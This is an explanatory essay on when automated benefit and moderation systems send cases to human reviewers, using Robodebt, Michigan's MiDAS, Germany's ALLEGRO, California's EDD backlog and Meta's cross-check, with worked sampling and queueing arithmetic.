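Medicaid offers some evidence that sending fewer cases to people can help beneficiaries. TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses* reports on research published in Health Affairs in November 2025, which examined enrolment data from March 2023 to March 2024. A government effort to automate renewals increased the number of people renewed and reduced procedural denials. An ex parte renewal spares beneficiaries what Danny Mintz of Code for America calls a 50-page packet, so they can't lose coverage for failing to return it.

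Automatic closure can also keep a case from reaching staff, but with much worse results. A beneficiary may return the form on time and still lose coverage because the state hasn't processed it when the system closes the case. To prevent this, 38 states now flag documents that have arrived and hold those cases back from automatic closure, up from 33 in 2025, according to Brooks and colleagues.

A low rate can also come from software that misses exceptions, as later cases in benefits show. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for moderating user content but a recall (the share of violations caught) of only 0.15%. Both figures can be right if violations are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts were violations, software that flagged nothing would still be right 99% of the time. YouTube may have calculated recall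 in an unusual way, since it reported almost perfect recall for advertisements. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, presumably after rounding, and a recall of 52%.

Suppose two agencies each handle 10,000 cases and escalate 200 of them, a rate of 2%. The first has 200 exceptions and escalates 180 of them. The second has 1,000 exceptions and escalates 150. Both publish the same escalation rate, but the first leaves 20 exceptions to the software and the second leaves 850.

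To tell the two agencies apart, people have to re-decide a random sample of the cases that the software decided. In a sample of 500, reviewers who recognised every exception would find about one at the first agency and about 43 at the second.

Real reviewers are less consistent than that. Meta measures how common violations are by having people label samples of content. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

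## Which cases should reach a person but do not?

A low escalation rate does no harm if the software correctly decides the cases it doesn't escalate. But software that selects its own cases for review relies on the same data and rules that produced its decisions, so it won't escalate a case when they lead to a clear but wrong result. Requiring higher confidence before a case can skip review helps only with errors made at somewhat low confidence, and a system built from fixed rules may not estimate its confidence at all.

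A person should have reviewed the application from the loan applicant whose severance pay did not fit any data field, but none did. Government systems in Australia and Michigan made thousands of errors of this kind.

### An income divided by 26

Australia calculates income support fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. For years, the Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared these reports with what employers told the tax office. From 2015 to 2019, it used the comparison to claim back supposed overpayments with as little staff time as possible, in a programme that Australians came to call Robodebt.

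*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of a public inquiry's final report, describes the method. The tax office had one income total per job for the period the employer had stated, often the whole tax year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period unless the recipient supplied other details that DHS accepted. If a fortnight's share was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

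Take a woman who earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then lost her job and claimed benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
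|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. DHS also charged many people a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, and that would bring the supposed debt to A$6,435.

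The woman reported her income honestly, and both her figures and her employer's total were correct. The mistake was to assume that she earned the money evenly over the tax year. If the employer had given the dates of the job, the system would have divided the A$26,000 among the first 13 fortnights and found no overpayment, but employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year. *The Conversation's Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that the assumption fits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

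*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the acting ombudsman for federal agencies (Glenn, 2017), describes the case of Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013, with pay that varied from one period to the next. The system gave her a debt of A$4,386.09. One of her employers had since closed and another had archived its records, but she found payslips and other evidence, and a manual reassessment cut the debt to A$507.55. By then a debt collection agency had demanded the full amount. Glenn found that in some other cases averaging worked in the recipient's favour, and those people had little reason to object.

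The software did not flag these errors, but several officials knew about the problem before the programme began. In November 2014 a policy officer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law and would make some debts too high. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes this advice. The commission found that a DHS official had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that a Social Services official had misled the ombudsman two years later.

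### The checks that Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, the comparison with tax data turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk and had staff investigate the top 20,000 or so. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information. DHS might raise a debt only after these steps. In the example above, the employer's payroll would have shown that the woman's wages stopped in December.

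Robodebt removed most of this work. DHS stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, and it accepted the tax office's figure as enough to raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The system could now turn a discrepancy into a debt by itself, where previously a person would have had reason to investigate. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the main online phase. Without those checks, DHS could plan for about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17.

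Recipients now had to do the investigating. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to direct recipients there too.

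Many people didn't respond. The letters went to the postal or online addresses in DHS's records, which could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted DHS, so it had good reason to expect that most recipients wouldn't respond and that the system would average their income.

Replying to the first letter, which asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, didn't necessarily help. The woman in the example would have confirmed the A$26,000 because it was correct, and the system could then have averaged it without warning her. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan describes a similar trap on the website, where clicking "Next" below a long legal text counted as admitting the overpayment.

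By January 27, 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of these people did owe money, and averaging can give the right answer for someone with steady pay, so the 76% is not an error rate. The government later conceded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion, but those totals don't separate people who owed nothing from people who owed something.

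Staff were supposed to help people whose records carried a "vulnerability indicator", people in remote areas and those who needed an interpreter. Ms C had no indicator. She later wrote to a minister that the stress had cost her a job and given her suicidal thoughts. Glenn noted that DHS had designed the indicator to show whether jobseekers could meet the conditions of their benefit. People who became vulnerable after leaving benefits might never receive one. The system could also hand a case to staff for manual treatment, but Glenn was initially concerned that the threshold was too high. DHS then changed it so that more of the complex cases went to staff.

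Involving staff did not guarantee that mistakes were caught either. In the year before the online launch, employees applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and they too relied on the tax data if nobody replied. Unlike in the online system, everyone who did reply spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. But the rules no longer required officers to look for the mistake when people did not get in touch.

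### Ten days to answer

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, MiDAS replaced about 400 employees who had reviewed claims.

A fraud case began with a disagreement in the data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that when it received conflicting information about a fact that mattered to a claim, MiDAS could stop payment and open an issue that established overpayments and, where applicable, fraud penalties. It also sent the claimant a questionnaire. For example, an employer might report that a worker had quit, while the worker had reported a layoff. One of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one, or whether anyone lied.

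The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, with no room for an open-ended explanation. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, or gave an answer the system classified as insufficient, MiDAS could cut off benefits and take money from wages and tax refunds. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a union federation's account that strongly favours the claimants, adds that the messages went to an online account, often six months or more after the person had gone back to work. It puts the penalty at 400%, plus 12% interest, so an alleged overpayment of US$1,000 would lead to a bill for US$5,000 before interest.

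MiDAS treated silence as evidence of fraud, but silence is good evidence only if guilty people are much more likely than innocent ones to leave the questionnaire unanswered. Suppose 1,000 claimants are sent the questionnaire, 100 of them have committed fraud, 60% of each group never see it, and everyone who sees it answers. Then 600 people don't answer, of whom 60 are guilty, so a system that finds all 600 guilty is wrong 90% of the time. Even if 90% of the guilty claimants didn't answer, they would be 90 of the 630 people who didn't, and 86% of the system's findings would still be wrong.

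Missing data made things worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, based on records the Detroit Free Press obtained, describes a major fault in importing data into MiDAS. As a result, the system often accused people of fraud without all the information needed for that finding. A simple rule might have caught at least this problem by sending any case with an incomplete record to an employee.

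MiDAS has two well-known error rates, and they have different denominators. The first, 92%, comes from the state auditor's February 2016 review, which found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This rate covers only appealed cases, and people with a strong case may have been more likely to appeal.

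The second, 93%, comes from the agency's later review of fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. Boing Boing (2016) reported that the agency found more than 20,000 of the accusations it had reviewed to be false. The 93% is a share of the reviewed findings only, which must have numbered at least about 21,500 for both figures to be right. The agency had not yet reviewed another 30,000 accusations from the same period. If 93% of those were also false, they would add almost 28,000 wrongly accused people, compared with 12,000 if 40% were false. The 93% rate is a reliable estimate for the unreviewed accusations only if the agency chose which cases to review at random, or if the two groups were alike in the ways that mattered.

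Government Technology links the 93% to the nearly two years in which MiDAS ran without active human oversight. The missing staff may not explain the whole failure, because an employee with the same incomplete data and the same instruction to treat silence as guilt might have reached many of the same findings. In the autumn of 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's results, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The value of that check would depend on whether they could look for the missing facts.

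### A match that leads to a question

Germany's Federal Employment Agency introduced ALLEGRO in 2014 for its means-tested unemployment benefit. ALLEGRO also calculates what people are owed and belongs to a network of systems that compare data, but Well and colleagues found that it left staff much more to decide.

An employee enters the facts of each case, some of which require judgment, such as whether the claimant's home is of an appropriate size and value and whether the people who live with the claimant should be supporting them. If the home is not appropriate, the claimant may have to sell it and live on the proceeds. ALLEGRO then calculates eligibility and the amount, and the employee checks the result, sometimes with a second colleague. A department head at the agency told the researchers that, "for now", "there is no end-to-end automation".

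ALLEGRO's fraud check is the closest comparison with Robodebt and MiDAS. Every three months, a separate system compares the agency's records with those of the pension insurer to find people who receive payments from both. An employee then looks at each match and decides whether it needs further investigation.

This is partly because German benefit law requires the agency to assess each claimant's individual circumstances, which allows for needs that the standard rate does not cover. An employee who makes that assessment has a chance to notice an unusual case even if the software would not have flagged it.

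The evidence that this works well is limited, though. The researchers read 30 legal and administrative documents but interviewed only six people, in 2019. Three of the six worked for the agency or a job centre, and the agency did not let the researchers talk to its software developers. A third of German municipalities didn't use the agency's software. The study shows that a benefit system can use automated calculation and still put a person on every case. But it gives no error rate to compare with Michigan's, so it doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate.

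Discretion could also hurt claimants. The two recipients in the study said documents had gone missing and staff had pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. Staff, not software, decided whether to cut someone's benefit for missing appointments or sending too few job applications, and they could cut it by up to 100%.

In 2019 the agency introduced an online form for renewing the benefit, and it was also lobbying for permission to process renewals without staff if nothing had changed. That is probably a sensible place to start automating more, since most such renewals should be simple. But the software would have to rely on the claimant's statement that nothing had changed, and it could not distinguish a claimant who misunderstood the question from one whose circumstances were the same.

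### Looking where nothing seems wrong

When staff review the riskiest cases, the results are a poor guide to the rest. Robodebt's planners seem to have overlooked this. The Royal Commission criticised them for assuming that there must be a lot of recoverable debt among the discrepancies nobody had investigated. A discrepancy wasn't necessarily an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the recoverable money in the 20,000 or so files they reviewed each year.

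DHS's manual reviews found a debt in about 80% of the riskiest discrepancies. At that rate, the other 280,000 discrepancies in a typical year would yield 224,000 more debts to collect, but at 30% they would yield only 84,000. Reviewing only the riskiest 20,000 every year would never show the actual rate among the rest.

If staff had fully investigated a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining discrepancies, the share of real debts in the sample would normally have been within about three percentage points of the true share. Precision depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the pool, so 1,000 cases would be about as informative for a million discrepancies as for 280,000. Those 1,000 investigations would have equalled about a twentieth of the reviews DHS was already doing each year.

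DHS's other figures were poor substitutes. In late 2014, its staff tried averaging on records from 2010–11 and got an overpayment in 94% of cases. In hindsight, that rate looks like a warning, because careful checks of the riskiest cases had found debts less often. But the test measured only how often averaging produced a debt, not how many of those debts were real.

Glenn reported that about 20% of cases in the online system ended with no debt after contact with the recipient, and objected to critics who called this an error rate. The objection was fair, since in those cases the recipient had cleared up the discrepancy before DHS raised a debt. But the figure does not measure false debts among people who never made contact. Complaint counts are an equally poor guide to false debts. The complaints DHS counted equalled less than 1% of the letters it sent, but Glenn thought it had settled many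 disputes by reassessing the debt without recording a complaint. The count also leaves out people who never appealed.

A later audit in Michigan shows how much a small sample can reveal. State auditors looked at 25 cases of misrepresentation and found that the agency had set the penalty wrongly, or not at all, in 21 of them (84%), according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors said the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly. This time many of the errors favoured the claimant, and people who escape a penalty are unlikely to report it. If the 25 cases were a random sample, the true error rate was very likely above 60%.

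Small samples work less well for rare errors. Suppose software decides a million cases and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong, or 1,000 in total. A random sample of 500 will miss all of them about 61% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 500 cases that is 0.6%, which still allows for up to 6,000 bad decisions in a million.

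An agency can learn more from the same number of checks if it samples more heavily from the decisions that can do the most harm. Suppose it has automated 90,000 approvals and 10,000 penalties, and staff check 300 of each. They find errors in three of the approvals (1%) and 90 of the penalties (30%). Applying those rates to all the decisions gives an estimate of 900 wrong approvals and 3,000 wrong penalties, or 3.9% of the total. Pooling the two samples would give 93 errors in 600 cases, or 15.5%, which is far too high because penalties make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions.

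The people checking the sample also need evidence that the software didn't have. Glenn concluded from Robodebt's business rules that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time. That could be true of the debt charged to the woman with the A$26,000 job. Anyone who recalculated it from the tax office's total would get A$5,850 again and mark the decision correct. Only her payslips or her employer's payroll would show the mistake. It also helps if the checkers don't know what the software decided, as with DWP's control group.

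Outside scrutiny could make such checks more likely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their business rules available to independent experts. Experts who saw the averaging rule could have spotted the problem without looking at any cases, though they would have needed a sample of cases to estimate how many people it affected.

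Sampling finds errors only in the cases that staff draw, so it does little for people whose cases weren't drawn until the agency fixes the cause. Moynihan suggests a stricter rule, that every automatic decision to impose a loss on someone should get a second review. This would catch errors the software makes with high confidence, because the review doesn't depend on the software flagging a case as uncertain. It would also be expensive. At its peak Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files that staff had previously reviewed in a year, so DHS would have needed far more staff or far fewer notices.

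DHS could have checked the averaged debts more easily before it reached that scale. In July 2016 it started the online system with a limited release of about 1,000 cases. If staff had asked the employers in those cases for fortnightly pay records, the department could have compared the real debts with the averaged ones. DHS released the system in full in September without properly evaluating even the earlier pilot.

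## What happens when reviewers receive more cases than they can handle?

Sending more cases to people helps only if those people can get to them. Suppose the software receives 10,000 cases a day and a team of reviewers can decide 100. Cases arrive at random, handling times vary at random too, and the team works like one fast reviewer. Queueing theory then gives a simple formula for the average time from escalation to decision, in days:

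1/(100 − cases escalated per day)

| Cases escalated per day | Escalation rate | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80% | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.95% | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 0.99% | 1 day | 99 |
| 105 | 1.05% | Keeps rising | Grows by five a day |

Waits can grow even when the average number of new cases is below the team's capacity, because reviewers can't save unused time from slow days for busy ones. Suppose a team can review 100 cases a day and receives 80 on Monday and 118 on Tuesday. Arrivals average 99 a day, but the team runs out of work on Monday and ends Tuesday 18 cases behind.

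If a system processes 10,000 cases a day, an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point in the escalation rate can raise the number sent to reviewers from 95 a day to 105. A team that can review 100 a day would then fall behind by five cases daily. After 250 working days, the backlog would be 1,250 cases, and a new case would take twelve and a half days to reach the front of the queue. If escalations then fell back to 95 a day, the team would need another 250 working days to clear the backlog.

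### Ten times too many claims

In 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, received far more claims than its staff could process. The governor sent in a team led by a state official and the founder of Code for America. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) reports that about 60,000 claims a day arrived online in one week that August. The system sent 40% of them, or 24,147 a day, to staff, who had never processed more than 2,400 in a day in 2019 or 2020. An experienced employee could process 24 claims a day, so EDD would have needed about 1,000 such employees doing nothing else.

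The 2,400 may understate what the staff could do, since only about 2,300 claims a day had needed them before the pandemic. Richardson and Pahlka write elsewhere that EDD had the capacity for 3,622, which is still only 15% of what was coming in.

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) paid 88% of claims within three weeks in 2019. For claims from April to September 2020, it paid 80% within that time, according to the California State Auditor (2021). The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that in the year after Congress created emergency unemployment programmes, 48 of 53 state agencies failed to pay regular claims on time and at least 6.2 million workers waited a month or more for benefits.

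EDD's escalation rate fell while the number of claims sent to staff rose tenfold, so anyone who watched only the rate would have thought automation was going well. The California State Auditor reports that software processed about 60% of initial claims in August, compared with about 30% in the three months before the surge. The share that went to staff therefore dropped from roughly 70% to 40%.

Hiring made things worse at first because EDD had its most experienced processors train the recruits, which left them too little time for claims. In September, it stopped taking new applications for two weeks so that staff could catch up. They worked through 246,000 of the 1.6 million backlogged cases, according to Route Fifty's *California’s Unemployment Backlog Grew to Over 1 Million Applications* (2020). At that pace, clearing the rest would have taken about another 11 weeks, even with no new claims.

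A backlog figure can also combine different kinds of cases. Of the 1.6 million, about 600,000 were applications that EDD had not processed, and about a million were claims it had interrupted after they began, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020). By December, EDD's public dashboard showed 685,700 claims. The auditor found that fewer than 20,000 of them were unpaid because EDD still had work to do. Another 345,700 were waiting for the claimant to certify that they were still eligible, and most of the rest needed work that wasn't holding up a payment.

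In January 2021 EDD cut the time claimants had to send in that certification from 120 days to 30. More than 250,000 claims then dropped out of the published backlog, although the change didn't result in anyone being paid. Some of those claimants may have been held up because they couldn't reach the call centre.

### Cross-check

A backlog also built up in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain flagged posts extra review before the company removes them. The most detailed account is the December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

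About 660,000 users and other entities were on Meta's cross-check lists in October 2021, according to the company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, news publishers, celebrities, valuable advertisers and human rights defenders. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences if it removed something by mistake.

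Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post once software or a moderator found that it broke the rules. A listed user's post went to a regional team instead. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, a more specialised team reviewed it. A few posts went on to lawyers, public relations staff and company leaders. The post stayed up during all of these reviews, and any reviewer who found no violation could end the process.

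There is a reasonable case for doing this. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day, some of which would have silenced journalists in war zones. But Meta told the Board that it would rather leave up too much of this content than remove too much, because of the "perception of censorship".

A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta said it had never intended to run a constant backlog, and blamed rising volumes and limited staff. It added that the backlogged posts were probably of low severity.

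That seems inconsistent with what happened when the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The Board cites press reports that the video was online for over a day and had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. A wait of little more than a day would have compared well with the programme's averages, but posts get most of their views soon after they go up.

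Meta judged the programme by what it calls the overturn rate, which is how often the extra review cleared a flagged post before anyone had appealed. The rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year, and Meta wanted it to be high. But a reviewer who wrongly clears an advertiser's post raises the rate just as much as one who corrects a real mistake.

Meta removed a post only if every reviewer agreed that it broke the rules, so wrong clearances could easily build up. If two reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a bad post, it stays up 19% of the time. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. A blind recheck of a sample would have shown whether they were.

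In 2021 Meta added a second queue open to posts by any user. Software chose posts for it by weighing factors such as how sensitive the topic was, how many people the post would reach and how likely the flag was to be wrong. The same regional teams handled both queues and had to review the listed users' posts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta carried out its original decision.

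Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they reached in this second queue broke no rule. If the same was true of the posts that timed out, Meta acted wrongly on at least 70% of those, though the true share may be lower because the software put likely mistakes near the front. The shortage of reviewers still hurt ordinary users who had broken no rule, and it kept listed users' posts online longer, including posts that broke the rules.

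Meta later reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, 90% of the cases from the first half of 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than cases in the previous half-year. A 96% cut would reduce five days to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10%, which may well include the slowest cases.

Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that in March 2025 Meta was looking for ways to extend cross-check to more users. Meta then put more money into a system that sends decided cases to other reviewers to get a majority vote. This may well improve accuracy, but it also uses review capacity. If the average case needs two reviews, a team that can do 100 reviews a day decides only 50 cases.

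### Ways to shorten a queue

An organisation can hire more reviewers, but that takes time, as California found. It can also rank the cases. Meta says it ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were harmless or trivial.

Ranking can greatly speed up decisions on the top-ranked cases. Suppose 50 of the 105 cases that reach the overloaded team each day are urgent, and reviewers drop other work to decide them. Urgent cases then take an average of 1/(100 − 50) days, or 0.02 days, the same as if there were no other cases. That leaves capacity for about 50 of the remaining 55, so the backlog still grows by five a day and consists almost entirely of cases ranked as unimportant. Some will never get a decision. Richardson and Pahlka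 found work items in EDD's queue that dated from 2013.

Facebook closed some low-ranked cases without reviewing them, instead of letting them pile up. In March 2020, when the pandemic left it short of moderators, it warned that nobody would review some of the posts that users reported. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*, it was still closing reports in June 2023, telling users "we weren't able to review your report this time". Meta said its criteria included how serious a threat the post was likely to be and how many people would probably see it, but declined to say how many reports it closed.

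Facebook took down none of the several anti-transgender comments the Axios reporter had reported. After the reporter contacted its press office, it removed all but three. Facebook had previously said it couldn't review at least one of the removed comments, and had found others acceptable. We can't calculate an error rate from one person's experience, but it does suggest that some of the closed reports were valid. Meta replied that rule-breaking content was extremely rare on its platforms. That could be true of everything people see there, but we would still learn little from it about the posts people report.

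An organisation can also escalate fewer cases, by lowering its threshold or dropping a fixed rule. At EDD, identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims sent to staff. The system flagged some people only because they gave a middle initial that was missing from the Social Security records. From May to July 2020, staff identified 804 imposters in 183,167 identity cases, or 0.44% (Richardson and Pahlka give .04%, a misprint).

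Richardson and Pahlka advised EDD to switch off the least useful flags until it had a better identity check. EDD delayed because it thought the surge in applications was a sign of more fraud. It was right to worry about fraud, but these flags seem to have done little to stop it. In the cases reported in the news, the imposters' claims had gone through automatically, which is easy for someone who has the victim's details. Richardson and Pahlka estimate that the delay sent hundreds of thousands of extra claims to staff.

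In October EDD introduced ID.me, an online identity service, and the share of online claims that went through automatically rose from about 57% to over 90%. But in the first eight weeks about 20% of the people whom ID.me considered legitimate, just under 144,000, couldn't prove their identity that way. They had to apply by phone or on paper, which still took up staff time. EDD's percentage covers only online claims, so it excludes some of the hardest cases.

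Reviewers can also hurry, and even a small increase in speed can greatly shorten waits. If the team receiving 105 cases a day spends 10% less time on each, it can decide 111 a day, and the average time to a decision falls to about 0.16 days. The shorter waits are visible immediately, but extra mistakes stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. During the pandemic, the US Department of Labor suspended its system for measuring the accuracy of unemployment payments so that states could put more staff on claims. A later audit by the department's Office of Inspector General criticised the department for putting the volume of claims ahead of accuracy. Even so, the six states in the audit paid only 70% of initial claims within 21 days. The value of a hurried review also depends on factors discussed later, such as loan officers' fatigue and insurers' very fast sign-offs.

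### When waiting becomes the decision

The longer the queue, the more the holding rule matters. If nobody ever gets to a case, the holding rule decides it.

| Case | While it waits | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| California claim with an identity flag, 2020 | EDD pays nothing | The claimant stays unpaid |
| Listed user's post in cross-check, 2022 | Stays up | Stays up |
| Ordinary user's post in cross-check, 2022 | Stays up for two to four days | Meta carries out its first decision, such as removal |
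| Post in a user report that Facebook closes | Usually stays up | Usually stays up |

The better rule depends on how many of the waiting cases deserve a refusal and how much harm each kind of mistake does per day. According to the staff's findings, EDD held up about 227 legitimate claims for every imposter it caught. If those findings were right, withholding the money was worthwhile only if paying an imposter for a week did more than about 227 times as much harm as leaving a genuine claimant without money for a week.

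The staff may have missed many imposters, though. Tens of thousands of people never answered EDD's identity requests, and its employees assumed they were fraudsters. Richardson and Pahlka doubted this. They had seen unopened mail in the field offices, and 7,695 work items were waiting because the address was too long for the database. If a fifth of the held claims were fraudulent, there would be only four legitimate claims for each fraudulent one. Paying first might also attract more imposters, and Richardson and Pahlka themselves call organised fraud a serious risk to the state.

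California did pay first and check later on some other questions. To get money out faster, it suspended some eligibility checks, including the regular checks on people already receiving benefits. CBS News' *State Auditor Rips California EDD For Being Unprepared* reported that up to 4.1 million claimants might have to repay some or all of the money as a result. They got help without waiting, but some could end up in debt through no fault of their own. The state still had to do the checks, so it had only postponed part of the backlog.

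A platform has options between leaving a post up and taking it down. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta remove or hide the most severe posts during review, and consider slowing the spread of others. It also suggested that Meta choose the default using its own figures. If reviewers clear 80% of a certain kind of flagged post, leaving such posts up is right 80% of the time, whereas if they clear only 10%, hiding them is right 90% of the time. A platform that measures this separately for each rule and language can set a default for each, provided its reviewers' decisions are reliable.

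### Counting the delay before escalating

The Board also wanted Meta to hire enough reviewers for the posts it selects, and warned it not to select fewer posts instead. That advice makes sense when most reviews correct a mistake. But when an organisation can't add capacity quickly, it has to decide which reviews are worth the delay they cause.

The basic cost rule leaves out the delay that each extra case causes for the cases queued behind it. For the team that can decide 100 cases a day, one more case adds 100/(100 − cases escalated per day)² days of total waiting time, including its own wait. That is a quarter of a day when 80 cases are escalated per day, four days at 95 and 100 days at 99.

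Suppose a review costs €10 and an error €40, as before, and each day of delay costs €1 per case. Without delay, the threshold is 75%. At 80 cases a day, the full cost of a review is €10.25, which lowers the threshold only to about 74%. At 95 cases, the cost is €14 and the threshold falls to 65%. At 99, the cost is €110, far more than the €40 error the review might prevent, so the system should escalate fewer cases until the queue is shorter.

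Lykouris and Weng turn this idea into a rule based on queue length. When a post arrives, their algorithm calculates the total loss expected over the time it will circulate if the decision is left to the software, then multiplies that by a scaling factor. It escalates the post only if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Queue length serves as a proxy for the delay the new post would impose on others.

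In the earlier example, leaving the decision to the software caused an average loss of 0.5 for a mild insult and 2.5 for a phrase that is occasionally a real threat. If these are losses per hour, both types circulate for 20 hours, and the scaling factor is 0.2, an insult scores 2 and a possible threat scores 10. The algorithm then sends reviewers another insult only if no more than two insults are already waiting, and another possible threat only if no more than ten possible threats are.

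If half the reviewers leave, the queues fill up and the algorithm escalates less. When the queues are short, it can send reviewers posts that a fixed band would have left to the software. A free reviewer gets the oldest post from the type of post with the longest queue, with queue lengths adjusted for how quickly people can review each type.

Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with an ideal one that has the same number of reviewers but no waiting. In their simplest example, one post arrives each period and a single reviewer takes two periods per post on average. If the software decides everything, the reviewer has nothing to do. Sending everything to the reviewer isn't much better, because the queue grows by one post every two periods. If each post circulates for 500 periods, a post that arrives after 500 periods has about 250 others ahead of it and waits about 500 periods for a review.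 From then on, the reviewer is always busy but makes almost every decision too late for it to matter.

Under either of these policies, the extra loss compared with the ideal can grow in proportion to how long posts circulate. With the congestion-aware rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so the bound doubles if posts circulate four times as long. A fixed threshold can't guarantee this bound, since every post that arrives might fall on the side where the software decides alone. Lykouris and Weng prove that no rule from a broad class can achieve slower than square-root growth in the worst case.

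Lykouris and Weng also simulated 500,000 periods with two types of post. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeated. Even all nine could review only three quarters of the posts that arrived. Lykouris and Weng compared their congestion-aware rule with five others: software only, people only, one type of post only (two versions), and a rule that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue. The congestion-aware rule stayed close to the ideal throughout. The other five did much worse, and their losses generally rose in proportion to how long posts circulated.

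This is good evidence that taking the queue into account helps, but the simulation's conditions favored the rule. The simulation gave the algorithm the distribution of harm within each type and how long posts would circulate, which a real platform would have to estimate. It also assumed, as before, that reviewers make no mistakes.

The rule suits social media better than benefits. When the queue is full, the rule leaves the decision to the software. An agency that doesn't let software refuse anyone, like DWP with its advances, can't do that with cases the software would refuse. It has to approve more of them automatically, find more reviewers or let people wait. Posts also matter less as they get older, so skipping an old one does little harm, but a claimant who has waited two months for money probably needs it more than someone who applied yesterday.

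## When do reviewers overrule the machine, and are they right?

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides improve decisions. Suppose software recommends yes or no on 100 cases and gets 90 right, and a reviewer overrides 20. Each override therefore either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the 20 include all ten of the software's mistakes, the reviewer corrects ten and creates ten, so 90 of the final decisions are right, the same as without a reviewer. If the reviewer picks the 20 at random, they will include about two mistakes and about 18 correct recommendations, so only about 74 of the final decisions will be right.

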